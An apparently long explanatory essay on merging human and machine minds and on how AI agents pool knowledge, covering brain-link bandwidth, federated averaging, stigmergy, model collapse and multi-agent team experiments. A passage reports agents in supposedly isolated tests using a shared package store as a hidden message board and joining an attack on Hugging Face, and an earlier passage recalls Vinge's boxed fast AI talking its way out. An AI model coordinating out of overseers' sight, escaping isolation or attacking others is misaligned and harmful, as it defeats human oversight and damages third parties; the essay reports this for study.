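Joining would give people little influence if they could not keep up. Sandberg estimates that speech and body language carry 10 to 100 bits per second, where one bit answers one yes-or-no question. He cites researchers who put the capacity of conscious thought at about 100 bits per second. The corpus callosum, the bundle of nerves joining the two halves of the brain, could in theory carry about 10¹⁰ bits per second, and he thinks two people would likely need that rate to become parts of one mind.

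At 100 bits per second, one second of that traffic would take

10¹⁰ ÷ 100 = 10⁸ seconds ≈ 3.2 years

Sandberg thinks that compression could reduce the traffic by a factor of 10 to 100, but sending one second of it would still take between 12 and 116 days. Vinge hoped that a connection to the optic nerve would carry about a million bits per second, enough to send one second of uncompressed traffic in just under three hours. These are rough estimates from the 1990s, and Sandberg says a much slower link might be enough to form a hive.

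Researchers have since worked on connecting brains to one another. Goertzel wrote in 2015 that people could not yet share thoughts directly, although laboratories had taken first steps. In *Merging Minds*, Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues describe rapid progress in this work and expect it to affect how people understand agency and responsibility.

A faster link to the brain would not by itself make a person decide faster. If she can consciously consider about 100 bits per second and the link delivers a million, the rest must either wait or influence her without her considering it. In the second case, she would be part of a very fast system, but most of what it did through her brain would not be her decision.

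The gap could be far larger if the network's other members were machines. Vinge imagined a mind that thinks a million times faster than the people who have locked it up, to show that it would eventually talk its way out. At that ratio, the machines would have the equivalent of almost two years to think about a question while Marta thought about it for one minute. The ratio is only an illustration, but any large difference in speed would give the machines a reason to proceed without her.

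Goertzel accepts much of this. He writes that people who fused completely with far more powerful AI would become a relatively insignificant part of the result. He therefore thinks it matters which technology matures first. If brain interfaces come first, human mindplexes could form and decide how far to merge with AI. If powerful AI comes first, only people who "value humanity but not individuality" would choose a human mindplex over fusion with the machines. Goertzel reported in 2003 that the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of merging with machines, expected both human-level AI and direct links between thought and computers to mature between 2040 and 2060. That would leave little time for human mindplexes to form first.

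In a later book, Goertzel suggests that a machine takeover would look quite different if people slowly became the machines, because they would feel they were turning into a new kind of humanity. They might well feel that way, but someone whose machine half doubled in power every year could feel like the same person throughout even as their human half contributed less and less to each decision.

### Values instead of computation

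Defenders of merging can concede that people would add almost no computing power to a network but argue that people would supply its values. Vinge comes close to this argument when he writes that programs that inform their users should also take guidance from them. In art, he wanted to combine the machine's ability to generate images with the human sense of beauty.

Slowness matters much less on this view. Picking one plan out of 1,024 takes only ten bits, because ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish that many options. Marta could convey her choice in a second, even at Sandberg's lowest figure for speech. Her choice could still determine what happened, even if machines had spent two years of their own time preparing the plans.

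Marta's choice would determine less than it appears to if the machines had chosen which 1,024 plans to show her. Values also affect details that no list of plans can cover, such as how much noise a new road may make or whose house it passes. And her values would have to remain her own, which is doubtful if the network adjusts what she wants.

The reply also weakens the case for joining. If ten bits are enough, Marta can send them by voice or ballot without connecting her brain. A transhumanist could answer that ballots and contracts convey too little. Goertzel similarly argues that a written specification always oversimplifies what a business client needs, and that a collaborator who understands the client's goals does better work. A link that conveyed why Marta cares about a valley might guide the machines better than her vote on a dam. However, the link would be most useful if it ran one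 way, so that the machines could learn her values but not change them.

People would still need a way to combine their values when they disagreed. Chislenko asked whether democracy, which he called decision-making by "body count", could work once it was unclear what counted as a person. Vinge expected parts of a self to be copied and merged as the task required. If Marta made ten copies of herself, a rule of one vote per mind would give her eleven votes. If the five climbers merged completely, the same rule would leave them with one. People who wanted influence would therefore have a reason to copy themselves and avoid merging.

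## How AI systems pool human knowledge and share it with one another

Engineers can use simple arithmetic to combine what two copies of an AI model have learned, because each weight in one copy does the same job as the weight in the same position in the other. Two people would struggle to exchange thoughts this directly because no two brains store an idea in the same way. AI systems can also gain and share knowledge without matching weights. They train on what people have written, pass learned skills to one another, and leave text and tools where other systems can find them.

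### Training on what people have written

A language model starts with random weights. During training, it predicts the next token in a piece of text. A program compares the prediction with the token the writer used and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. After training on trillions of tokens, the model can answer questions that draw on millions of texts, though it can reproduce few of them word for word.

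In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that a large AI model is more like a library or a market than a mind. It is a cultural technology because, like writing and print, it gives people access to what others have learned. It is a social technology because, like a price, it condenses scattered information into a form people can use. Someone who asks a chatbot to write a cover letter is drawing on thousands of earlier job applicants, and on the workers whose ratings of the model's answers helped to train it.

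Condensing knowledge in this way always discards some of it. Before 2008, central banks followed a few key variables that looked stable, and they paid little attention to the housing market, where the financial crisis was building. Farrell and colleagues expect models to have a similar weakness, being most accurate about situations common in their training data and least accurate about rare or new ones.

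They also claim that large models are not agents and that making them bigger won't turn them into agents. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, one of the four co-authors, announced the paper on his website, where he wrote that language models are "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval" (Shalizi, 2025). He and Henry Farrell repeated the claim in *AI as Social Technology* (2026). Another co-author, James Evans, has since co-written a paper that presents a rather different picture. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) agrees that a model's weights are a compressed residue of human communication, but it also describes agents that copy themselves, give the copies parts of a task and recombine the results.

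The two papers give compatible accounts of where the knowledge came from. The claim about agents is out of date, because developers now routinely build agents from such models. Models can also do more than summarize human text. Evans and colleagues report that models rewarded only for correct answers began to write out arguments between different points of view, which nobody had trained them to do. Such rewards let a model learn from its own attempts, though it still starts from what people wrote.

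### Averaging weights

Much useful text never reaches a training set because it is private, such as the messages on people's phones. In *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2017), McMahan, Moore and colleagues introduced federated averaging, which lets a model learn from such data without collecting it. A server sends the same weights to every device. Each device trains its copy on its own data and returns the new weights, and the server averages them:

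w = (n₁/n) w₁ + (n₂/n) w₂ + … + (n_K/n) w_K

Here w_k is the value of a weight on device k after training, n_k is the number of examples on that device, and n is the total across all K devices. The server computes this average for every weight in the model and sends out the results, and then the next round begins.

Suppose Anna's phone holds 300 messages and Ben's holds 100. One weight in their keyboard's model makes it more likely to suggest "Mum" than "Mam", and it starts at 0.50 on both phones. Anna writes "Mum", so training raises her copy to 0.62. Ben is Welsh and writes "Mam", so his falls to 0.30. The server computes

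(300/400) × 0.62 + (100/400) × 0.30 = 0.54

Ben's phone now favours "Mum" more strongly than it did before he contributed. A plain average would have been 0.46, but it would have given each of Ben's messages three times the influence of each of Anna's.

Averaging the weights of separately trained networks depends on a common starting point. McMahan and colleagues trained two small networks to recognise handwritten digits, each on different examples. The averaged network did better than either original when both had started from the same random weights, but worse than either when they had started from different ones. This is because a weight that helped to detect a loop in one network might then have served an unrelated function in the other.

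Later systems try to avoid Ben's problem or to do without the server. *CollectiveFL* lets devices learn directly from several neighbours whose models make decisions in a similar way, so Ben's phone could learn mainly from other Welsh phones. But most such systems still depend on a central server, whose failure can stop the whole process, according to CORDIS, the European Union's research database. *Model Swarms* combines language models that have already specialised. It treats each model's weights as a position and moves the models towards the best positions any of them has found. It needs as few as 200 examples, and it beat 12 other ways of combining models by up to 21%.

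Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, sees weight sharing as a fundamental advantage of digital minds over biological ones. A brain's knowledge is tied to its particular neurons, so a teacher has to put it into sentences, from which a pupil slowly builds something similar. Thousands of identical models can each train on different material and then average the changes to their weights, so that every copy learns from all of it. Hinton puts a typical sentence at about 100 bits. A fairly small model, with a billion weights of 16 bits each, sends 16 billion bits in one exchange. A person would need 160 million sentences to convey that much, which would take about fifty years at one sentence every ten seconds.

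The comparison is between sizes of messages, though, and a large message needn't contain much knowledge. If one copy of a model trains on a thousand-word report about a bridge, all its billion weights may change, but the changes cannot contain more information about the bridge than the report did, and the report is a far smaller message to send. The stronger part of Hinton's argument is that the copies can divide up the reading and share what they learn. A thousand doctors can each read a different thousand case histories, but each would then need a great deal of time to learn what the others had learned.

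This advantage has limits at present. Models from different companies generally cannot average their weights, because they differ in size and starting point. One model can still learn from another by training on its answers, but Hinton considers this much slower and closer to human teaching. Developers mostly combine weight changes during training, when many processors work on parts of the data at once. The weights normally stay fixed after release, so when an agent learns how a hospital keeps its records, the other copies of its model do not automatically learn it.

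### Passing on a learned skill

*A collective AI via lifelong learning and sharing at the edge* (Soltoggio, Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues, 2024) proposes to remove that last limit. Many separate machines would keep learning throughout their use and share what they learn, much as Chislenko imagined robots warning one another about banana peels. A care robot that had learned how to help one patient out of bed could pass the skill to robots in other hospitals. The team compared the idea to the Borg from Star Trek. Andrea Soltoggio, who led the work, told TNW (2024) that robots without lifelong learning would not adapt to their users, and that learning might take too long without sharing.

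Each of these machines would keep its own skills and take from the others only what it needed, so they would not all have to end up with the same model, as Anna's and Ben's phones do. One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on a new task tends to overwrite the weights it used for earlier ones. A robot that learned to open doors from another robot might lose its ability to climb stairs.

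*Multi-Agent Distributed Lifelong Learning for Collective Knowledge Acquisition* (2017) presents an early method that splits an agent's knowledge into a general part and settings for each task. Neighbouring agents exchange only the general part and gradually bring their versions into agreement. For a robot that opens doors, the general part might cover gripping and pulling, while the settings would describe one particular door. *Policy Search, Retrieval, and Composition via Task Similarity in Collaborative Agentic Systems* (2025) presents a more selective method, in which an agent looks for others that have faced similar tasks, retrieves their policies (the rules by which they choose actions) and combines them with its own.

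These are still research projects. *Networked AI* (2026), which reviews the field, finds that systems for continual learning generally learn in isolation or share within small groups. Language-model agents can now pass on a skill much more simply, by writing it down. If an agent discovers that a supplier's website rejects addresses with commas, it can save a note, and any other agent that reads the note will have the skill, whichever company made its model.

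### Leaving text and tools for others

Notes of this kind are a form of stigmergy, the coordination through traces that Heylighen saw in termites and Wikipedia. The biggest experiment on stigmergy among AI agents so far is *SwarmWorld*, which Subhadeep Pal, Fiona Wang and Markus Buehler at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published in August 2026. According to the Vietnamese news site Soha, the researchers placed 200 agents on a 72-by-54 grid with deposits of materials such as chitin, cellulose and seaweed. Droughts, storms and pollution struck at intervals. The agents, which had no assigned roles, had to find materials, build devices and write programs to control them so that the environment would withstand the shocks.

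The researchers compared four conditions:

| Condition | Same world | Can copy others' programs | Can talk, teach and trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full culture | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No communication | Yes | Yes | No |
| No explicit culture | Yes | No | No |
| Independent search | No | No | No |

For the best-of-N baseline, 100 agents searched independently in 100 separate worlds, and the researchers took the best result on each measure.

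According to *SwarmWorld* (2026), a summary by the technology research institute Envisioning, AI agents usually reused a device after observing it rather than after another agent described it. In one case, an agent built a chitin device that switched on when humidity reached 0.35. Without exchanging any messages with the builder, another agent found the device, copied its program, raised the threshold to 0.50 and installed it in a device of its own to compare the two. The agents also specialised, with some exploring widely while others stayed to build and maintain devices.

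For the final test, the researchers removed every agent and exposed the devices to droughts, pollution and storms. The score measured how much service all the devices in a world kept providing. The shared world without explicit culture scored 0.0446 on average, about 25% more than the 0.0356 of the best independent worlds. A lone agent could still compete when the aim was to make the single best device. Downes (2026), in *SwarmWorld*, quotes the researchers' conclusion that interaction helps most when success depends on building up and maintaining a whole set of technologies.

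The 25% gain is weaker evidence for inherited knowledge than it may seem, because it comes from agents that could neither talk nor copy programs. They could only see changes around them, such as a dwindling deposit or a new machine, which may have been enough to stop them building the same thing twice. But the score adds up the work of all the devices in a world, and even the best lone agent had to build its whole village by itself, so part of the gain may come from having more builders in one place. It would help to know how a hundred agents' separately built devices would score if placed together in one world.

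A much smaller experiment isolates the effect of the trace. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a place to store notes. In one run, an agent had to multiply the digit sum of 861298, which is 34, by a number it didn't have. That number was the digit sum of 659838, which is 39, and only another agent could compute it. The instructions described the store as a convenience for the agent's own work, and no agent knew that others existed. Each of these two agents saved its digit sum, checked the store again, found an entry it had not made and submitted the right answer, 1,326.

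With OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both agents got the joint answer in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 when a second researcher rebuilt the experiment from a written description. They never got it when each agent had a private store instead. The result also depended on one sentence in the instructions, which asked agents to check their workspace again before submitting. Without it, the agents looked at the store only once, before their partners had written anything, and the number of runs in which any agent read another's entry fell from 50 to 1.

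The store could spread mistakes as well as answers. In the same run, two agents with unrelated tasks both saved a result under the name "eighth_term", and the second entry replaced the first. The first agent then read 77 where it had written 52. It noticed the discrepancy only because it had already solved the problem, and it submitted its own, correct number. An agent that relied on the store would have had no warning, since entries did not show who had written them. *Instant Software Factories* (2026), which describes agents that write software through a shared board, cites evidence that teams without central checks can spread errors, and therefore requires review agents to approve each change.

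People may not know that such a channel exists. Abrahamsson and colleagues write that in July 2026, agents in supposedly isolated OpenAI tests used a shared store of software packages as a message board. About 1,200 agents were on it, and roughly 700 joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. A trace can also outlast the agent that left it. Cognizant's *What Happens When AI Agents Build Societies* (2026) describes TerraLingua, a simulated world where agents with limited lifespans leave notes about food and routes that other agents find after the writers have died.

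### Knowledge that never enters the pool

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic account of why some knowledge is hard to pool. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued against central planning on the ground that much of what an economy needs is "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper knows which vessel is about to leave half empty, and an estate agent knows which house will be free for a month. This knowledge is scattered among millions of people, changes daily and is lost in statistics. Hayek thought that the people who have it must be free to act on it, and that they could learn what they need to know about everyone else from prices.

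Training on text has the defect Hayek described. A model can learn what people have written about shipping, but the half-empty ship will have sailed before any model trains on a report of it. Federated averaging trains models where the knowledge is held, but averaging them dilutes that knowledge, as Ben found. Stigmergy comes closest to Hayek's solution because each agent acts on what it finds locally. Hayek described prices similarly, as signals left by other people's purchases.

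Hayek's planners had only paper forms, whereas an AI agent can read every ship's cargo list as it changes. His argument is therefore weaker against AI agents when the knowledge consists of facts that somebody could record, but it holds up better for what people are willing to give up. If a flood threatens a farm, an agent can learn from sensors which fields will go under, but not whether the farmer would rather save the orchard her grandfather planted or the barley that pays the mortgage. She may not know herself until she has to choose. Hayek made a related argument in 1968, that competition is a way of discovering facts that nobody would otherwise have known.

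### Models that learn from models

Models now write much of the new text on the internet, and later models train on it. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024) suggests that people and AI systems may already be producing a stream of data from which AI systems can develop a cumulative culture, each generation building on the last. The risk is model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models lose quality and variety.

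It begins with rare things. Suppose that a regional word appears in one of every thousand sentences people write. A model learns this frequency exactly and writes 1,000 sentences, and a second model trains on those alone. The chance that none of them contains the word is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If a rare word doesn't appear in the text that one model generates to train a second, the second model never learns the word, and no later model that trains only on the second model's output can recover it. Over enough generations, nearly every rare word will be left out at some point.

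Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated the effect in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, a second on the first one's output, and so on. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The models degraded much less when the researchers kept a tenth of the original articles in each round of training.

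That last result matters because developers don't delete the old internet whenever they train a new model. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared replacing the data in each generation with adding to it. For a simple statistical model, linear regression, they proved that replacement makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, n. If the old data stay in the pool, the error is at most proportional to

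1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

which never exceeds about 1.64, however large n becomes. After ten generations, the error is ten times its starting value with replacement and at most 1.55 times with accumulation. Their experiments with models of text, images and molecules pointed the same way.

Researchers still dispute how serious a threat model collapse is, meaning the decline of models trained on other models' output. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob et al., 2024) proved that in some settings even a small share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer et al., 2025) replied that the literature uses eight different definitions of collapse, and that the most catastrophic predictions assume conditions that developers avoid. Developers can also filter synthetic text, keeping a program only if it runs or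 a proof only if a checker accepts it. A sudden collapse of all models therefore looks unlikely, but a slow loss of rare material, such as regional words, is more plausible because a filter that rewards typical answers would remove it.

### Whether people still add to the record

Keeping the old record protects models from losing the knowledge in it, but they also need new writing to learn what people have discovered since. There is evidence that chatbots reduce one source of such writing, the public questions and volunteer answers that programmers post on Stack Overflow. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs compared activity on Stack Overflow with activity on similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and on mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then less useful.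 Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to these sites. Experienced users cut back as much as beginners, and the quality of posts, judged by readers' votes, did not change significantly, so chatbots were not just replacing easy questions.

This is better evidence than the site's long decline, which began years before ChatGPT, because it includes comparison sites. But the finding doesn't apply to every community. *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) found a similar fall on Stack Overflow but none in programmers' groups on Reddit, perhaps because people go there for company as well as answers. Wikipedia has so far mostly lost readers rather than contributors. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs it, reported in October 2025 that human page views had fallen by about 8% in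 a year, and it blamed chatbots and search engines that answer questions directly. It fears that fewer visitors will mean fewer volunteers.

Answers on Stack Overflow are public, so anyone can read them, including rival AI companies. A programmer who asks a chatbot instead may explain the problem, reject two wrong solutions and report that the third worked, but only the company that runs the chatbot has a record of the exchange. People can therefore keep supplying knowledge to AI systems while adding less to the knowledge they share with one another. Farrell and colleagues point out that producers and distributors of information have always needed each other and fought over the proceeds, and they expect the central ownership of large models to make the conflict worse.

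AI systems depend on what people write, but this gives people little control over how their writing is used. Job applicants whose cover letters were used to train a model never chose to contribute them, and they cannot easily withdraw them afterward. One programmer who refuses to post makes no noticeable difference, because millions of others have written similar things, so programmers could bargain over the terms only as a group.

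People's value as a source will also vary by subject. In SwarmWorld, the agents could test devices in a simulator, so they could discover something new without asking anyone. AI systems can do the same wherever they can test an answer, as with a program or a proof, and they will depend less and less on what people write about those subjects. But they could not have used a simulator to find out whether the farmer would save the orchard or the barley.

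## When a team of AI agents outperforms its members

When AI agents share what they know, every message uses tokens that could have gone toward the task. Working as a team is therefore worthwhile only if it beats best-of-N, the best result from N agents working separately. Some experiments published in 2026 found large gains over separate work, and others found none. The experiments used very different tasks, which explains much of the disagreement.

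### Searching and combining

When several people search a large house for a lost ring, any of them could find it alone, so each extra searcher helps even if they don't talk to each other. But a cook who has to avoid every guest's allergies must hear from all of the guests, and each extra guest means one more message that might not reach her.

Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, give a formula for each kind of task. For a search, it is the familiar formula for separate attempts, 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, where p is one agent's chance of success. When a task combines private information, each of N agents holds one piece, and whoever solves it needs the other N − 1 pieces. If each piece reaches that agent with probability q, the chance that all of them do is

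qᴺ⁻¹

The first number rises as the team grows, and the second falls:

| Agents | Search, p = 0.3 | Combining, q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| 16 | 0.997 | 0.21 |

Any member might be the one who hears from everybody, so the chance that at least one does can be up to N times the figure in the last column. Very large teams still have a low chance, because even that upper limit is only 0.29 with 50 agents. For one recipient among sixteen agents to be as likely to hear from everybody as one among four is at q = 0.9, q would have to rise to about 0.98.

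Agents that must combine private information can do almost nothing without communicating. In a search, agents already do well without communicating, and each added agent improves the result, so communication helps only if it improves on what the same number of silent agents would achieve.

### Passing on verified progress

Many searches have stages, and an agent that gets through one stage can tell the others how. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this helps on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple grid games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules, the goal and the effect of each control by playing. Each game has six to ten levels, and the later ones depend on lessons from the earlier ones.

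The teams consisted of three or five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model that rarely finishes these games alone. The researchers chose it because they wanted a model with room to improve, and the games are now easy for newer models such as GPT-6 Astra. The agents had no leader or roles, but they shared a log for messages and a board for measured results. Each agent was instructed to claim a different approach at the start, report findings with evidence, and adopt a teammate's approach only if its results were clearly better. Even then, the agent was to keep one variation of its own.

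A team of five finished 8.0% of its games, compared with 2.2% for the best of five separate agents. Matching the team would take 33 separate agents. A team of three finished 4.6%, compared with 1.4% for the best of three separate agents, and matching it would take 13. The teams wrote nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of separate agents, so comparing them by number of agents overstates their advantage. Even so, the researchers calculate that separate agents would need 4.9 times as many tokens as the five-agent team to match its success rate.

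The five-agent team's complete wins all came from four of the 25 games. On one of these, LP85, the team won 65% of its 20 runs, while a lone agent won none of 64. Those 64 failures are compatible with a solo success rate of up to about 4.6%. Even at that rate, at least one of five agents working separately would win only 21% of the time, so extra attempts cannot explain the team's result.

Giving a single agent more actions did not produce the same gain either. On another game, SB26, a single agent with five times the usual number of actions never finished, while the team of five finished in 15% of runs and the best of five separate agents in about 8%. When the five agents had to share one agent's budget, they did worse on both games than a single agent with the whole budget.

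Park and colleagues explain the gain with a model of a relay. Suppose agent A needs two hours for the first stage of a task and eight for the second, while agent B needs seven hours and one. If they work separately, A finishes after ten hours and B after eight. If they share each solution as soon as one of them has it, they finish in three. With m stages, where Xᵢⱼ is the time agent i needs for stage j, the two finishing times are

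separate: minᵢ (Xᵢ₁ + Xᵢ₂ + … + Xᵢₘ)

team: minᵢ Xᵢ₁ + minᵢ Xᵢ₂ + … + minᵢ Xᵢₘ

In this model, a team never takes longer than the same agents working separately. With a single stage the two times are equal, and the gap tends to widen as stages are added. The games fit this pattern. The five-agent team's success rate was 1.2 times that of five separate agents at the shallower levels and 3.6 times at the end of a game.

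The model assumes that sharing takes no time or effort, that agents can recognise progress, and that they keep searching in different ways afterwards. The last assumption fails if all the agents copy the leader, which Park and colleagues call herding. If k agents behave like only g independent groups, the team works at the speed of g agents. Five agents that amount to two groups would take 2.5 times as long as five independent ones. Copies of one model are especially prone to this because they tend to make the same mistakes.

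The researchers found similar gains on longer problems where a program could score every attempt. One problem was to pack irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle. After three hours, the best of 20 three-agent teams scored 0.945 and the best of 60 lone agents scored 0.883, with the same total agent-hours in each group. The winning team's log shows its agents building on one another's work. One agent suggested placing each piece where it would touch as many others as possible, but its own program for this was slow, and the score barely moved for half an hour. A second agent rebuilt the method from the first agent's message, without reading its code, and made it fast enough to try every orientation of each piece. A third then gave extra weight to placements that touched the sides of the rectangle.

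In *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a similar arrangement on an open question in physics. Up to 48 Claude Opus 5.5 agents searched for theoretical materials in which a fragile quantum state would survive at higher temperatures. They tried to enlarge the energy gap that protects the state, and an automated evaluator tested every proposal. Starting from one design, the best swarm enlarged the gap by a factor of 10.8, while six isolated agents enlarged it by factors of 1.1 to 3.2. The large gains required changing two properties of the design together. Agents in one 18-member swarm did this in 45% of their proposals, compared with fewer than 1% for isolated agents, because swarm members could reuse settings that different members had found.

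This is good evidence that the agents combined their findings, but it doesn't test the swarm against best-of-N. Each swarm agent used fewer tokens than an isolated one, but a swarm has many more agents, so it may still have used more tokens in total. A fairer comparison would be between an 18-agent swarm and the best of 18 isolated agents.

Communication did not help on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands on a computer. A team of two agents succeeded 60.7% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a single agent and 62.4% for the best of two agents working separately. The official grader runs only at the end, and the checks available during the work are often incomplete. In one task, agents setting up a mailing list could test whether people could subscribe, but the official grader also tested whether announcements arrived and whether people could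 unsubscribe.

Park and colleagues conclude that agents benefit from sharing when they can verify progress along the way. The Terminal-Bench result supports this only weakly, because it rests on two team trials and four solo trials. The comparison also favours separate agents, which submit two finished attempts and count as successful if the grader accepts either one. Someone without access to the grader would have to choose between the two attempts, whereas the team delivers one result.

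### Training agents to help one another

In these experiments the agents cooperated because a written prompt told them how, but models may also need to be trained to cooperate. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, said that earlier reasoning models preferred to work alone. He explained that they had been trained alone and that messages from other agents disrupted their work. OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents, but Brown has said little about the method.

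The method that Jha and colleagues call s³ is fully public. It works as follows:

1. Four copies of a small model receive a problem. Each has its own copy of the task and an allowance of 8,192 tokens. It can message one teammate or all of them, and read its own messages, whenever it chooses.
2. The team earns one reward, R = S × (1 − 0.25c). S is 1 if at least one agent solves the problem and 0 if none does, and c is the fraction of the team's total allowance that it used.
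3. Eight teams attempt the same problem separately. The training program subtracts the average reward of the eight from each team's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary.
4. If a team's score is positive, training makes everything its members wrote more likely in future. If the score is negative, training makes it less likely. The program updates the model in this way 200 times.

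Suppose two of the eight teams succeed, one using 40% of its tokens and the other 80%. Their rewards are 0.9 and 0.8, and the other six teams get 0. The successful teams' scores are then about +1.9 and +1.6, and each of the others scores about −0.6. Every token from a team gets the same score, so a message that helped a teammate gets as much credit as the answer. Useless messages from a winning team also get credit, but over many problems they should appear about as often in losing teams, so the effects should cancel.

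The researchers tested one task of each kind. In the combining task, each agent received a number between 1 and 99, and one of them had to list all the numbers in order. In the search task, the agents looked for the exit from a maze of 391 rooms, which was usually too large for one agent to search completely within its allowance. The table shows how often groups of four succeeded on new problems after training. A dash marks an untested combination.

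| Training | Listing the numbers | Finding the exit |
|---|---|---|
| Messages, shared reward | 93% | 90% |
| Messages, individual reward | 13% | 91% |
| No messages, shared reward | – | 70% |
| Imitation of successful teams | 35% | – |
| Four agents trained and tested alone | – | 80% |

With individual rewards, an agent that announced its number helped only the others, so many agents learned to read their messages first and never send any. Late in training, silent agents were right 5.6% of the time and those that sent messages 1.8%, although silence made the team less likely to succeed. Agents that serve different users could have the same incentive to stay silent. The shared reward removed this incentive, and nearly every agent learned to announce its number once, at the start. In the maze, the type of reward made no significant difference, because an agent looking for the exit also benefits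 from its teammates' reports.

The measured benefit of communication in the maze also depends on the baseline. Teams that communicated did 19 percentage points better than teams given the same training without messages, but only 9 points better than agents trained to work alone. The 9-point gain is the better estimate of what a team adds, and it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A 7-point gain with six agents was significant, but the gain almost vanished with eight because eight agents working separately nearly always found the exit.

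Combining became harder as teams grew, by more than the formula predicts. A 93% success rate with four agents corresponds to a q of about 0.976, which would give 84% with eight, but the actual rate was roughly 55%. Every method performed poorly with sixteen. The agents had trained only in groups of four, and in a larger group each member has more messages to keep track of in its context.

Jha and colleagues present this organisation as emerging from a shared goal, but the agents had some help. The prompt for the number task included an example of an announcement. In the maze, the agents first learned from scripted demonstrations in which explorers claimed branches and reported dead ends. Without these demonstrations, the trained teams had no significant advantage over separate agents. The study also covered only two tasks and small models, with one training run per condition.

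Unverified reports caused trouble here too. If an agent says that a branch of the maze is empty, its teammates can check only by walking through it. Communicating teams succeeded in 61% of the mazes where some member had read a false report about the branch with the exit, and in 89% of the others.

### Teams on an equal budget

Engineers more often build teams with fixed roles, such as a planner, an executor that acts and a critic that looks for mistakes. Such a team calls the model two or three times per step, where a single agent calls it once, so any improvement may come from the extra calls. In *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of the team structure from that of the extra calls. They used an automatic search to improve the prompts of a three-role team and of a single agent, and gave both searches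 the same total number of model calls. All roles ran on one small model with seven billion weights.

The team completed 76.9% of 134 household tasks in a text-based simulator, and the single agent completed 75.4%. The team completed nine tasks that the single agent failed, and the single agent completed seven that the team failed, a difference that chance could easily produce. The team used 1.8 times as many calls per task. The search had left the planner's and critic's prompts empty, and the critic never changed what the executor did.

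This is a fair test of that kind of team, but it is weak evidence about the relay that Park and colleagues describe. The three roles worked on one situation and agreed on one action at a time. They did not explore different paths, and none could discover something the others had no chance to see. A larger model might also make better use of the roles.

Results for teams of coding agents are more mixed. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) asked agents to rebuild 200 programs. The agents could run the original program and read its documentation but could not see its code. A lead agent could delegate planning, coding or testing to workers. Teams did better than a single agent but cost three to seven times as much, so the result does not show that a team beats three to seven separate attempts by single agents.

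Most of the benefit came from planning. When workers only planned, the team did as well as one whose workers did everything, at half the cost. The planners could each probe a different part of the unknown program and report what it did. Even with cheap planners, a strong lead got 47.5% of an all-strong team's improvement for 13.9% of the added cost. But when cheap workers wrote code, the team did worse than the lead working alone. Adding planners kept helping as teams grew, but beyond four workers, extra code writers mostly produced more files for the lead to fit together.

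The best use of workers changed with the task. In a smaller test, the agents received a skeleton of each program, with its files and functions already laid out. Planning then helped less, and delegating the writing helped most.

*When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers a general rule for dividing work. It represents a task as a network in which each step is linked to the earlier steps it relies on. A bridge is a link whose removal would split the network in two. Work on either side of a bridge can go to different agents, because only one result has to pass between them. If the steps are heavily interlinked, each agent keeps needing details from another agent's context.

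They compared a single agent with three existing ways of organising up to four agents. On command-line tasks, the single agent succeeded 76.7% of the time and the teams between 67.5% and 71.5%. The single agent also did better at writing whole programs from a document of requirements. On research reports and everyday office tasks, two of the three kinds of team beat the single agent. The researchers' own method, which hands over work only where it predicts a bridge, scored 71.8 on the office tasks against the single agent's 53.6, and came close to the single agent but did not beat it on the command-line tasks. These figures are for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the pattern was similar with GPT-5.6 Luna.

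Teams can also reduce the damage from a bad handover by checking it. In *AutoSwarm*, Li, Li and Huang (2026) let an agent start work that depends on a teammate's result only after a reviewer has accepted that result. They report that their teams outperformed single agents on programming, planning and financial analysis.

### Speed and the Navier–Stokes swarm

A team can also be useful because it finishes sooner, even if one agent would get there in the end. Economists describe this with an exponent, λ, which measures how well a task can be shared out. In the usual form of the model, N workers get through the job

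Nᵞ times as fast, with γ = λ

as one worker would. If λ is 1, a hundred workers are a hundred times as fast. Below 1, they get in each other's way. Understanding AI reports that Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, puts λ between 0.5 and 0.7 for swarms of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which he considers close to economists' estimates for human teams.

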